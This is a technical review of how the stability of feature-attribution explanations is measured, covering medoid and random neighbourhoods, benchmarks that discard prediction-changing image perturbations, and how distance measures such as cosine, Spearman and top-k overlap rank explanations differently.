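No dataset comes with the true stability of its explanations, so Vascotto and colleagues check the scores indirectly. They train three neural networks of similar accuracy but different sizes and record whether the networks predict the same class for each test row. They assume that unstable explanations occur in regions where the networks also tend to disagree.

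For each threshold, they calculate the share of agreeing rows and the share of disagreeing rows with stability scores above it. Plotting one share against the other as the threshold varies gives a curve. The area under it (the AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing row has a higher stability score than a randomly chosen disagreeing one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

One merit of this check is that a constant explainer gets an AUC of only 0.5, because its scores are the same on every row and so cannot separate the two groups.

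The table shows the ensemble's results, with AUCs averaged over the three networks. The number of disagreeing rows is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Dataset | Robust rows at 0.80 | Disagreeing rows | AUC, medoid | AUC, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beans | 74.6% | 23 of 500 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Cancer | 62.0% | 4 of 50 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Mushroom | 0.0% | 0 of 400 | – | – |
| White Wine | 7.5% | 14 of 200 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
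| Adult | 63.4% | 101 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Bank | 65.2% | 56 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Heloc | 62.8% | 125 of 500 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Ocean | 79.1% | about 1,550 of 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The medoid neighbourhood has a higher AUC than the random one on five of the seven usable datasets, but its mean AUC is only 0.62, against 0.60 for the random one. With the simple average of attributions, the mean AUCs are 0.58 for the medoid neighbourhood and 0.57 for the random one, which scores higher on Adult, Bank and White Wine.

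Some of these comparisons are weak evidence. Cancer has only four disagreeing rows, so moving one of them in the ranking could change the AUC by up to 0.25. Adult has 101, and the random neighbourhood's AUC is 0.13 higher there, the largest gap in the table. Ocean has far more disagreeing rows, and the medoid neighbourhood has the higher AUC there, but at 0.52 its scores barely distinguish the two groups.

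It is unclear why random perturbations did so well on Adult. One possibility is that most of its features are categorical and the random method changes categories more often. The resulting rows are unrealistic, but they would then reveal instability that small steps towards a medoid miss.

One weakness of the check is that networks tend to disagree near decision boundaries, so any quantity that decreases near them should get a good AUC, including the model's confidence in its prediction. A stability score would be more impressive if it predicted disagreement better than confidence did.

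### Should realistic neighbours get higher scores?

Vascotto and colleagues list six properties that a good measure of robustness should have. The fourth requires the score to be higher for an on-manifold neighbourhood than for an off-manifold one. They find that their measure has this property and cite the higher scores as a reason to use the medoid neighbourhood in their later results.

That reasoning is circular. If a measure must give realistic neighbours higher scores to count as good, those scores cannot also show that testing with realistic neighbours is more accurate. A tester can also get higher scores by reducing α, because smaller perturbations usually change the explanation less.

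The property is also too strong to hold for every explainer. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so it scores 1 in both neighbourhoods. There is no general reason for explanations to vary less near real data. Decision boundaries often run between groups of real records, where the model's behaviour can change quickly. Far from the data, a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any straight line, so its gradient stops changing. The reason to use realistic neighbours is that they resemble the inputs people will ask about, and this reason would be just as good if they got lower scores.

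The average rank correlation can be negative, despite the stated range of 0 to 1, so zero is not the worst possible score. Unrelated rankings would score zero on average.

### Later tests on rare events and other explainers

Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, used the method on a network that predicts frost in Poland from eight weather variables. Frost occurs in 1% of the rows. When they switched from the medoid neighbourhood to Gaussian noise, the stability scores of Integrated Gradients changed more for frost events than for ordinary days. They conclude that rare events are particularly vulnerable to unrealistic perturbations.

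Another explanation is that most medoids probably represent ordinary weather, since 99% of the rows are frost-free. Moving a frost event towards them makes it more typical, so the test may never try more extreme conditions, whereas Gaussian noise shifts values in both directions.

With the medoid neighbourhood, frost events had average scores of 0.98 for DeepLIFT, 0.89 for Integrated Gradients, 0.79 for the ensemble and 0.77 for LRP. But the network's F1 score for frost was 0.51 on the test set, which means it made nearly two errors (missed frosts or false alarms) for every frost it correctly predicted. Many of the explanations are therefore for wrong predictions, even if they are stable.

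*Beyond single-model XAI* repeated the check against disagreement, this time between the three kinds of model. The neural network's explanations, from DeepLIFT, had an AUC of 0.70 on Adult but 0.39 on Bank and 0.05 on White Wine. An AUC of 0.05 means that rows on which the models disagreed nearly always had more stable explanations than rows on which they agreed, the reverse of what the check assumes. The models disagreed on only 24 White Wine rows, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a result this extreme.

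In the same paper, Vascotto and colleagues compared explainers on the neural network. Across five datasets, DeepLIFT's average score ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, LIME's from 0.18 to 0.56, and SHAP's from 0.09 to 0.36. SHAP's score of 0.09 on Heloc means that a small step towards a nearby record left the feature ranking almost unrelated to the original one. They take these low scores as evidence that LIME and SHAP are inherently unstable, and exclude both from their main analysis. Part of the instability could be sampling error, which one could check by explaining the same unperturbed row twice.

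*Rethinking Robustness*, the 2025 paper that argues for taking the model's outputs into account, uses generative adversarial networks to produce the similar inputs for its test. In each, one network learns to generate data that another cannot distinguish from real data. The paper's measure is meant to reveal weaknesses in the attribution method, not in the model it explains. A generator can follow curved or irregular data more closely than straight lines between medoids can, but as Sarpong and Commey point out, the tester then has to verify a second model.

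Neither approach keeps the explainer itself near the data. LIME and SHAP evaluate the model on artificial inputs around every row they explain, even when the row is realistic. Patel notes that an adversary can exploit this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. Integrated Gradients has a similar weakness because its path from the baseline can pass through unrealistic inputs. An on-manifold test therefore restricts which rows are explained, but the explanations may still depend on how the model behaves away from the data.

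The purpose of the explanation determines whether that dependence is a fault. Patel cites a distinction between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data, neither of which is always correct. An engineer who expects unusual or corrupted inputs has good reason to test stability with unrealistic rows. An applicant who wants to know whether the reasons for a refusal would hold for someone similar needs a test with rows that could describe real people.

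## Image classifiers: discarding perturbations that change the prediction

The medoid tests use perturbations tuned so that, on average, at least 95% of the copies keep their predicted class. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) instead fixes the strength of each perturbation and discards every copy whose predicted class changes. For some perturbations of photographs, this removes more than 99.9% of the copies.

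### Two maps of different classes

For an image classifier, an attribution vector is a map with one number per pixel that explains the score of one class, normally the predicted one. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "tabby cat" and a brighter copy "lynx". The first map marks the pixels that support "tabby cat" and the second marks those that support "lynx". The maps should differ, so the distance between them is a poor measure of the explainer's stability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that tests that keep perturbations that change the prediction do not distinguish fragile explanations from a sensitive model. The objection applies to MESD, which does not filter out these perturbations.

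The filter is older than their benchmark. The relative stability scores that Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2022 used only neighbours with the same predicted class. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, can return an empty value when the prediction changes, but this option is off by default.

A tester could also explain the original class in both images. Both maps would then concern the same score, so the tester would not need to discard any perturbations. However, the second map would show what supports "tabby cat" in an image that the model classifies as a lynx, which few users would want to know.

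### Design and measures

The benchmark covers 70,000 images from three collections: ImageNet, COCO (scenes with several objects) and CIFAR-10 (images of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224). The classifiers are three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-T) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune the classifiers on each collection.

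They rotate each image, shift it, brighten it by a factor of 1.5, add noise, or compress it as a JPEG at quality 40. Each perturbation has a single strength. The explainers are Integrated Gradients, LIME, GradientSHAP and Grad-CAM. GradientSHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients, using randomly sampled baselines. Grad-CAM weights the activations in a late layer of the network by their gradients, which gives a coarse 7 by 7 map.

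Three measures compare the maps. The first, the structural similarity index (SSIM), measures spatial agreement. Within a small window of the maps $a$ and $b$ it equals

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2s_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(s_a^2+s_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean attribution in the window, $s^2$ the variance, $s_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The score for the whole map is the average over windows. The other two measures are the Spearman correlation $\rho$ and the Jaccard overlap $J_k$ of the top $k$ locations. The composite score is

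$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\mathrm{SSIM}+\frac{\rho+1}{2}+J_k\right).$$

The rescaling gives two unrelated rankings a rank agreement of 0.5, which is easy to misread. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's published rank agreement appears to be rescaled, because their composites match the plain average of the three published components to within 0.005. If so, the 0.58 they report for LIME on ImageNet would correspond to a correlation of only 0.16, though they conclude from it that LIME preserves the relative ranking comparatively well. The correlation would be 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, with a rank agreement of 0.60, and 0.93 for Grad-CAM, with a rank agreement of 0.97.

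### Maps should move with the image

Unlike noise, rotation and shifting move an image's features to different pixels, so comparing attributions position by position can make a correct explainer look unstable. For example, if a row of five pixels has attributions (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the image is shifted one pixel to the right, a correct explainer returns (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Compared position by position, the two maps have a cosine distance of 1 and different top pixels. Shifting the second map back by one pixel makes them identical.

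Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn this into a requirement. If $g$ is a transformation that leaves the prediction unchanged, the attribution should satisfy

$$\phi(gx)=g\,\phi(x).$$

This property is called equivariance. Their score is the average cosine similarity between the two sides over all the transformations, or over a random sample when there are too many. They use it only for models whose predictions stay exactly the same under every transformation considered, so they need no filter. Ordinary image classifiers keep the same prediction only up to some angle of rotation, and testing them requires both a filter and realignment.

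More recent work uses equivariance to improve explanations. *DAVE* (2026) averages attributions over slightly transformed copies of an image to keep the parts of the attributions that move with the image. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains the classifier so that its attributions move with the image.

It is unclear whether the benchmark realigns its maps. The paper describes no such step, but Gajjar's project page for the benchmark, *FASS.app*, lists aligning the "perturbed and original inputs" before computing the scores. The answer affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that tests using only noise overestimate stability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer this from the average composite score, which is 0.497 for geometric perturbations (rotation and shifting) and 0.557 for brightness and noise. Without realignment, however, even a perfect explainer would score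 lower under rotation.

Comparing the maps without realigning them would also favour Grad-CAM. Rotating an image by 10° moves a pixel 80 pixels from the centre by about 14 pixels. After that shift, a finely detailed map no longer lines up with the original at all, but a Grad-CAM map has moved by less than half the width of one of its 32-pixel cells.

### How many copies survive the filter

The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) gives the retention rate for every network and perturbation. Only rotation and noise leave a useful number of copies in all three collections.

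| Network | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | COCO, rotation | COCO, noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 37.2% | 26.9% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 88.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.8% | 12.1% | 58.4% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 90.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 45.3% | 11.6% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 46.1% | 62.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.1% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 73.0% | 45.4% | 76.7% |

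Discarding the copies that change the prediction almost always leaves less than 0.1% of those made by shifting, brightening or compression. The exceptions are ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 0.6% of shifted copies and 9.0% of brightened copies left, and compression on COCO, with 11.7% of copies left for ResNet-50 and 0.3% for ViT-B/16.

Rates below 0.1% are suspiciously low. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so about 0.1% of copies would keep their class by chance even if the new prediction were unrelated to the old one. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the low rates to black borders left by shifting, to saturated pixels and to compression artefacts. But an image compressed at quality 40 is still easy to recognise, and it is odd that the networks keep 70% of their predictions under noise but almost none under compression. A processing error, such as passing the perturbed images to the network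 with the wrong pixel scaling, would explain this more simply. Until someone rules that out, the scores for these three perturbations are best ignored.

The paper's average retention rates don't seem to cover the same perturbations for every dataset. It reports 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10, and concludes that predictions are most robust on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure matches the average for rotation and noise alone, while the CIFAR-10 figure matches the average for all five perturbations. With rotation and noise alone, COCO averages 67%, slightly more than ImageNet.

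### Stability by explainer

The next table gives the composite score for rotation and noise, averaged over the four networks from the supplement's figures.

| Explainer | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | COCO, rotation | COCO, noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
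| GradientSHAP | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM scores highest and LIME lowest in all 24 combinations of network, collection and perturbation behind this table. The comparison is fair in that all four explainers are scored on the same images, because whether a copy passes the filter depends on the network and the perturbation, not on the explainer.

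Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to its low resolution, though. Its maps contain only 49 values, enlarged to cover about 50,000 pixels, so small changes disappear in the coarse cells. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar likewise compare the 7 by 7 map to a low-pass filter. Averaging the other explainers' maps over the same 49 cells before scoring them would show how much of the lead remains.

They also say rotation is more destabilising than noise for every explainer and dataset, but this is not true for Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP on CIFAR-10, or for LIME on COCO.

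The main paper's averages differ from the supplement's, and the main paper is also inconsistent with itself. It reports an average of 0.722 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but the lowest score it reports for any single network is 0.790, and an average can't be lower than every score in it. The supplement supports the 0.790.

### The selection effect

Filtering out perturbations that change the prediction also changes which cases the stability score describes. If a tester draws many neighbours of one image and few keep their predicted class, the score covers only the directions in which the prediction is steady. If each perturbation produces only one copy of each image, as the benchmark's totals imply, the filter removes whole images and leaves those whose predictions are hardest to change.

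This can distort comparisons between models by making a less reliable classifier appear to have more stable explanations. Suppose two models both have stability scores of 0.9 on each of 30 easy images and 0.6 on each of 70 hard ones. The first model keeps its prediction on all 100 images, so its average score is 0.69. The second changes its prediction on the hard images, so the filter removes them and its average rises to 0.90.

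Something similar may have happened on CIFAR-10 under noise. ConvNeXt-T has the lowest retention (11.6%) and the highest Grad-CAM score (0.65), while ViT-B/16 has a retention of 29.2% and a score of 0.60. The difference could come from the networks or from the images each one kept. The comparison is safer on ImageNet under noise, because the two networks have nearly the same retention (71.3% and 73.0%) and their Integrated Gradients scores are far apart (0.61 and 0.77).

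An average that weights each perturbation equally counts a score from a handful of images as much as one from thousands, which can reverse a ranking. On COCO, LIME scores well below GradientSHAP under noise and slightly below it under rotation. But averaging the supplement's scores over all five perturbations puts LIME ahead, 0.47 to 0.46, because LIME scores higher on the few images that are kept under shifting, brightening and compression.

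The filter does not always raise stability scores. A Quantus tutorial measures the average sensitivity of Integrated Gradients on 32 photographs, with 20 perturbations of each, and prints the results for 20 of the photographs. With the filter on, 8 of those 20 have no score. The other 12 have an average sensitivity of 0.0074, compared with 0.0064 for all 20 without the filter, so the filter makes the explainer look less stable here. It also removes a photograph's whole score, not just the perturbations that changed the class, so the results omit the photographs closest to a decision boundary.

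### What happens without a filter

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues applied reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise to every test image in three medical collections. They do not describe filtering out any of the corrupted images. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.91 on clean photographs of skin lesions, and its results on the corrupted ones were as follows.

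| Corruption | Accuracy | SSIM, Grad-CAM | SSIM, SmoothGrad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reduced contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM's similarity falls along with accuracy. Under JPEG compression, the prediction must have gone from right to wrong on at least 14% of the images, and some of the drop in similarity may come from those images. Repetto and colleagues conclude that natural noise can alter attributions "despite unchanged predictions", but individual predictions can change while overall accuracy stays steady. SmoothGrad's similarity hardly varies between the three corruptions, so changed predictions do not affect every explainer equally.

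Discarding perturbations that change the prediction makes little difference in other settings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested six text classifiers with typing errors, deleted or reordered words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. They removed each word in turn to find the one that most affected the prediction, and recorded how often a different word had the most effect after a perturbation. For BERT, this happened in 47.5% of all cases and in 47.1% of those where the predicted class stayed the same. Qwen 7B had the largest difference, at 14.7% and 12.5%. So changed predictions did not cause most of the instability they measured.

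Keeping the class fixed is also a loose requirement. A copy still passes if the model's confidence falls from 99% to 51%, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting that change too. *Rethinking Robustness* uses such a limit to define similar inputs, allowing the raw score of the predicted class to change by at most $\delta$. In its experiments, an existing sensitivity measure ranked explainers differently on well-trained and badly trained versions of a model, while its own measure ranked them in the same order on both. The paper treats this consistency as a sign of objectivity. But an explainer may really be less stable on one model than on another, and a measure should be able to detect that. A stricter filter also discards more copies, which makes the selection effect worse.

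### What to report with the score

Retention belongs next to every filtered score, separately for each model and perturbation and with the number of copies as well as the percentage. It also limits what the score can imply about the copies that the filter removed. If a fraction $r$ passes with an average score $S$, and scores run from 0 to 1, the average over all copies lies between

$$rS\quad\text{and}\quad rS+(1-r).$$

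For Grad-CAM with ConvNeXt-T under noise, this gives a range of 0.64 to 0.93 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the range is 0.07 to 0.96, which rules out almost no values.

A tester comparing models should also score them on the copies that all of them retained. In the example of the two models with equally stable explanations, both would then score 0.90. Reporting results with and without the filter, as Zhang and colleagues do, shows how much the filter changes them.

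The report should also state the strength of the perturbation, because a small increase can sharply change the share of copies retained. For one image in *Rethinking Robustness*, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the class of about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed 85%. Testing several strengths would show whether a score holds beyond one arbitrary setting. For rotations and shifts, the report should state how the maps were realigned and which part of the image was scored, since rotating an image cuts off its corners.

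Limiting the number of accepted perturbations can hide low retention. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* generates ten candidate perturbations per observation and accepts at most five. Two observations can therefore both contribute five even if all ten candidates would pass for the first and only five for the second, although the model's prediction is much more stable around the first.

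## Four distances on the same perturbations: an intrusion-detection study

The choice of distance can change which of two explanations appears more stable. Suppose that in change A, a perturbation moves one explanation from (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) to (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28), and in change B, another perturbation moves a second explanation from (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10).

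| Measure | Change A | Change B | More stable |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| L1 distance | 0.16 | 0.60 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 0.089 | 0.352 | A |
| Cosine distance | 0.016 | 0.115 | A |
| Spearman correlation | −1 | 1 | B |
| Top-2 overlap (Jaccard) | 0 | 1 | B |

In change A, every feature contributes about a quarter of the total, and no attribution moves by more than 0.06. But the gap between the first feature and the last is also only 0.06, so the order reverses completely. In change B, feature 1 starts 0.50 ahead of feature 2. Its attribution then falls by 0.30 while feature 2's rises by 0.15, leaving feature 1 only 0.05 ahead. The order stays the same, but the explanation no longer has one dominant feature.

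### Near-ties, normalisation and sign

Two features swap places only if their attributions move towards each other by more than the gap between them. Small gaps are unavoidable when there are many features. Suppose the absolute attributions of $n$ features add up to 1 and neighbours in the ranking are at least $g$ apart. The smallest attribution is at least 0, the next at least $g$, the next at least $2g$, and so on. Their total is then at least $g\,n(n-1)/2$, so

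$$g\le\frac{2}{n(n-1)}.$$

With 4 features, the smallest gap can be as large as 0.17. With 39 features it is at most 0.0013, and with the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image it is less than a billionth. Almost any perturbation will therefore change the order of some pixels.

Another weakness of Spearman correlation is that, with many features, changes at the top of the ranking hardly affect it. Swapping the top two of 4 features lowers it from 1 to 0.8, but swapping the top two of 39 lowers it only to 0.9998. If the most important of 39 features falls to 14th place and the 13 features it passes each move up one, the correlation is still 0.98.

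Normalisation matters only for some measures. Dividing a vector by a positive number does not affect its cosine distance, Spearman correlation or top-$k$ overlap with another vector, but it does affect L1 and Euclidean distances. If the tester rescales both vectors to a Euclidean length of 1, as Yeh and colleagues did, then

$$\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2=2\,(1-\cos(u,v)).$$

If each attribution vector is divided by its Euclidean length, Euclidean and cosine distance always rank neighbours in the same order, so there is no point in reporting both. Dividing by the sum of absolute values does not guarantee this, because vectors that spread their attribution over many features end up with a smaller Euclidean length.

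Subtracting the mean from each vector is more drastic. It turns cosine similarity into the Pearson correlation, which Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, call unstable when the attributions vary little. They vary little in change A, where the cosine similarity is 0.98 but the Pearson correlation is −1, because subtracting the mean of 0.25 removes nearly everything the two vectors have in common.

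Taking absolute values hides changes of sign. Suppose the loan applicant's normalised vector changes from (0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), so that the debt ratio now counts in favour of the application instead of against it. Spearman correlation and top-$k$ overlap on absolute values are both still 1. Ranking the signed values gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The cosine distance between the signed vectors is 0.27, and the Euclidean distance is 0.4.

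### Noise scaled to network traffic

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* applied top-5 Jaccard overlap, Spearman correlation, cosine similarity and a normalised L1 change to the same neighbours. The models use 39 features to classify network traffic as benign or as an attack. The data comes from a benchmark with 105 connected devices and 33 types of attack. The models were a decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 300 trees trained in sequence. They were almost equally accurate, with F1 scores between 0.981 and 0.984 on a balanced test set. The study explained their predictions with TreeSHAP, which does no random sampling, so the perturbations account for all the drift.

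The stability test used 100 observations, half of them benign and half attacks. For each one, the study generated ten candidate neighbours by adding noise to nine continuous features, including the traffic rate and the time between packets. The noise scale for feature $j$ was

$$\sigma_j=0.01\times\mathrm{IQR}_j,$$

where $\mathrm{IQR}_j$ is the feature's interquartile range in the validation data. The filter on class and confidence and the cap of five accepted candidates, both described earlier, left 480 neighbours for the decision tree, 471 for the random forest and 463 for XGBoost. The random forest had no acceptable neighbours for one observation, and XGBoost had none for two.

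For a normally distributed feature, this noise scale is about 0.013 standard deviations, which is near the bottom of the range Popoola and Sheppard tested if their features were standardised. The interquartile range has an advantage over the standard deviation because a few extreme traffic bursts hardly affect it. But about 95% of the validation data is attack traffic, so the interquartile range mainly measures variation among attacks. If a feature is nearly constant across attacks, the test barely perturbs it, even in benign traffic, where it may vary widely.

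The study also clipped every candidate to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the validation data. Clipping moves an observation outside this range to the nearest edge, which can change it much more than the noise does. Noise that is independent for each feature can also produce impossible traffic. For example, when an observation's minimum, average and maximum are equal, noise can push the minimum above the maximum. According to the paper, its perturbations do not completely simulate network traffic.

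### Results by model

The next table gives the mean for each model after averaging over the neighbours of each observation. Higher values mean greater stability, except in the last column.

| Model | Top-5 Jaccard | Spearman | Cosine similarity | Normalised L1 change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | 0.866 | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.162 |
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.097 |
| XGBoost | 0.783 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.189 |

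The random forest is the most stable model by all four measures. How the other two models compare depends on the measure. The decision tree is clearly more stable than XGBoost by top-5 overlap, but their cosine similarities are practically equal. The random forest is the most stable, but TreeSHAP took 701 seconds to explain 5,000 of its predictions, compared with 1.5 seconds for XGBoost.

Using medians instead of means changes the top-ranked model to the decision tree, which has a median cosine similarity of 0.9998 and a median L1 change of 0.037, against 0.9987 and 0.045 for the random forest. The paper distinguishes these medians, taken over all neighbours, from the means, which give each observation equal weight. This difference in weighting seems to matter little. Jaccard overlap is the only measure with both kinds of mean, and the decision tree scores 0.871 over neighbours and 0.866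 over observations.

The decision tree's mean L1 change is more than four times its median, so a minority of neighbours must have very large drift. This fits the jumps that decision trees produce at their splits, which the forest softens by averaging 150 trees.

The sharpest disagreement is between benign traffic and attacks.

| Model | Traffic | Top-5 Jaccard | Spearman | Cosine similarity | Normalised L1 change |
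|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | Attack | 0.867 | 0.982 | 0.909 | 0.279 |
| Decision tree | Benign | 0.866 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.046 |
| Random forest | Attack | 0.852 | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.144 |
| Random forest | Benign | 0.919 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost | Attack | 0.774 | 0.968 | 0.928 | 0.242 |
| XGBoost | Benign | 0.793 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.135 |

For the decision tree, Jaccard overlap and Spearman correlation show no difference between the attack and benign classes, but the L1 change is six times as large for attacks. For XGBoost, attack explanations are more stable than benign ones by Spearman correlation but less stable by cosine similarity and L1 change. The 95% confidence intervals for the two classes do not overlap on any of the three, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

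The decision tree's results suggest that attributions for attacks change in size or sign while the top five features stay mostly the same. The four measures cannot distinguish changes in size from changes in sign, because the two ranking measures use absolute values. Reporting how often a top-five attribution changed sign would settle the question. A security analyst might not mind if a feature's contribution shrinks but would want to know if it switched from indicating an attack to indicating normal traffic.

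Some of the gap between the classes may come from the test itself, since the noise scale and clipping limits depend mainly on attack traffic. This would not explain why the measures disagree, because they all compare the same pairs of explanations.

### Noise size and units of output

The study repeated the test with half and double the noise. Every model's explanations became less stable as the noise grew, but not in proportion to it. Quadrupling the noise from 0.005 to 0.02 interquartile ranges raised the mean L1 change by 70% for the decision tree, 95% for the random forest and only 29% for XGBoost. This may be because many observations lie so close to a split that even the smallest noise moves them across it. Clipping could have the same effect, because it moves an extreme observation by about the same distance at every noise scale.

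XGBoost's median top-5 overlap was 0.667 at all three noise scales, which corresponds to one replaced feature. Its mean overlap fell from 0.818 to 0.749. The median did not reflect this decline because the next possible overlap below 0.667 is 0.429.

Comparing magnitudes between models is less safe. XGBoost's attributions add up to a log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an attack, while those of the other two models add up to a probability. The limit of 0.05 on changes in confidence therefore constrains the attributions differently. A neighbour can move XGBoost's confidence from 0.96 to 0.9999 and stay within the limit, although the log-odds nearly triples, from 3.2 to 9.2. For the random forest, the sum of the attributions can change by at most 0.05. Normalising the attributions removes the units but not this difference in how far the output can move.

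The paper also gives no formula for its normalised L1 change. Doubling every attribution gives a change of 0 if the paper normalises each vector before taking the difference, but 1 if it divides the L1 distance by the L1 norm of the original vector.

### Exact overlap and small shifts in images

In images, exact overlap can make ordinary noise look like a serious failure. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced perturbations designed to change an explanation without changing the predicted class. They took absolute values and normalised the maps, then measured the effect with Spearman correlation and the share of the top 1,000 pixels that stayed in the top 1,000. As a control, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a 255-point scale. On 512 ImageNet photographs, this left less than 30% of the top pixels in common for all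 three explainers they tested. That is well above the 2% or so that two unrelated maps would share, but it still suggests that most of each explanation had changed.

However, Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape, only local pockets of importance. They also measured how far each map's centre of mass moved, and this shift matched the visible change better than Spearman correlation or top-1,000 overlap did. Their attack on the centre of mass produced the largest visible changes, although by those two measures it was about as effective as an attack on the top pixels.

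Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the network rather than to a fault in the explainers, because the gradient is correct at both images.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, trace part of the apparent fragility to the measure. As with the shifted images discussed earlier, a comparison position by position can collapse when the important pixels move only slightly. Their alternative counts a pixel as retained if it lies near one of the original top pixels. With $S_k$ and $T_k$ for the top $k$ pixels before and after the perturbation, and $N_w(S_k)$ for all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S_k$, the score is

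$$\frac{|N_w(S_k)\cap T_k|}{k}.$$

Setting $w=0$ gives the ordinary overlap. The next table compares results for an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on adversarial examples, using random noise on ImageNet with $w=3$.

| Explainer | Ordinary, exact | Ordinary, within 3 pixels | Adversarial, exact | Adversarial, within 3 pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
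| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

For the ordinary network, allowing small shifts raises every score but leaves the explainers in the same order. For the adversarially trained network, LRP is second by exact overlap but last when small shifts are allowed. With adversarial training, the exact overlap for Integrated Gradients falls from 0.26 to 0.19, while its score within 3 pixels rises slightly.

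These higher scores need a new point of comparison, because the tolerance also raises the score of unrelated maps. With $w=3$, each top pixel covers a square of 49 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels are scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, their squares cover about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{49}{50{,}176}\right)^{1000}\approx 62\%$$

of it. An unrelated map would then score about 0.62, compared with 0.02 for exact overlap. Top pixels usually cluster, which lowers the chance level, so a tester should estimate it for each map by comparing explanations of unrelated images.

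Kamath and colleagues also require the top pixels to be spaced apart, so that they don't all come from one small region. This raises LRP's score on the ordinary network from 0.25 to 0.75. But spacing out the pixels makes their squares cover more of the image, which would raise the score even for unrelated maps.

They also showed people pairs of maps, one for an original image and one for a perturbed copy, and reported that 70% of responses agreed with the new measure and 30% with exact overlap. This is weak support for the new measure because of how they counted the responses. They counted a response for exact overlap only if the person preferred the original map. They counted it for the new measure if the person said that the maps were the same, that both suited the image but were dissimilar, or that the perturbed map was better. Someone who picked one of the two maps at random would therefore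 have supported the new measure half the time.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) still uses exact overlap to compare the explanations of different trained models. It reports the overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, which at least shows whether a conclusion depends on $k$. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan divides images into small regions before comparing explanations, so shifts of a pixel or two matter less. Tan also adds the agreement on the top one and top three regions to a Spearman correlation, to reduce the influence of the background.

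### Does cosine similarity predict rank agreement?

Many studies of attribution robustness use the Kendall rank correlation. It looks at every pair of features and subtracts the share of pairs that changed order from the share that kept it:

$$\tau(a,b)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(a_i-a_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(b_i-b_j).$$

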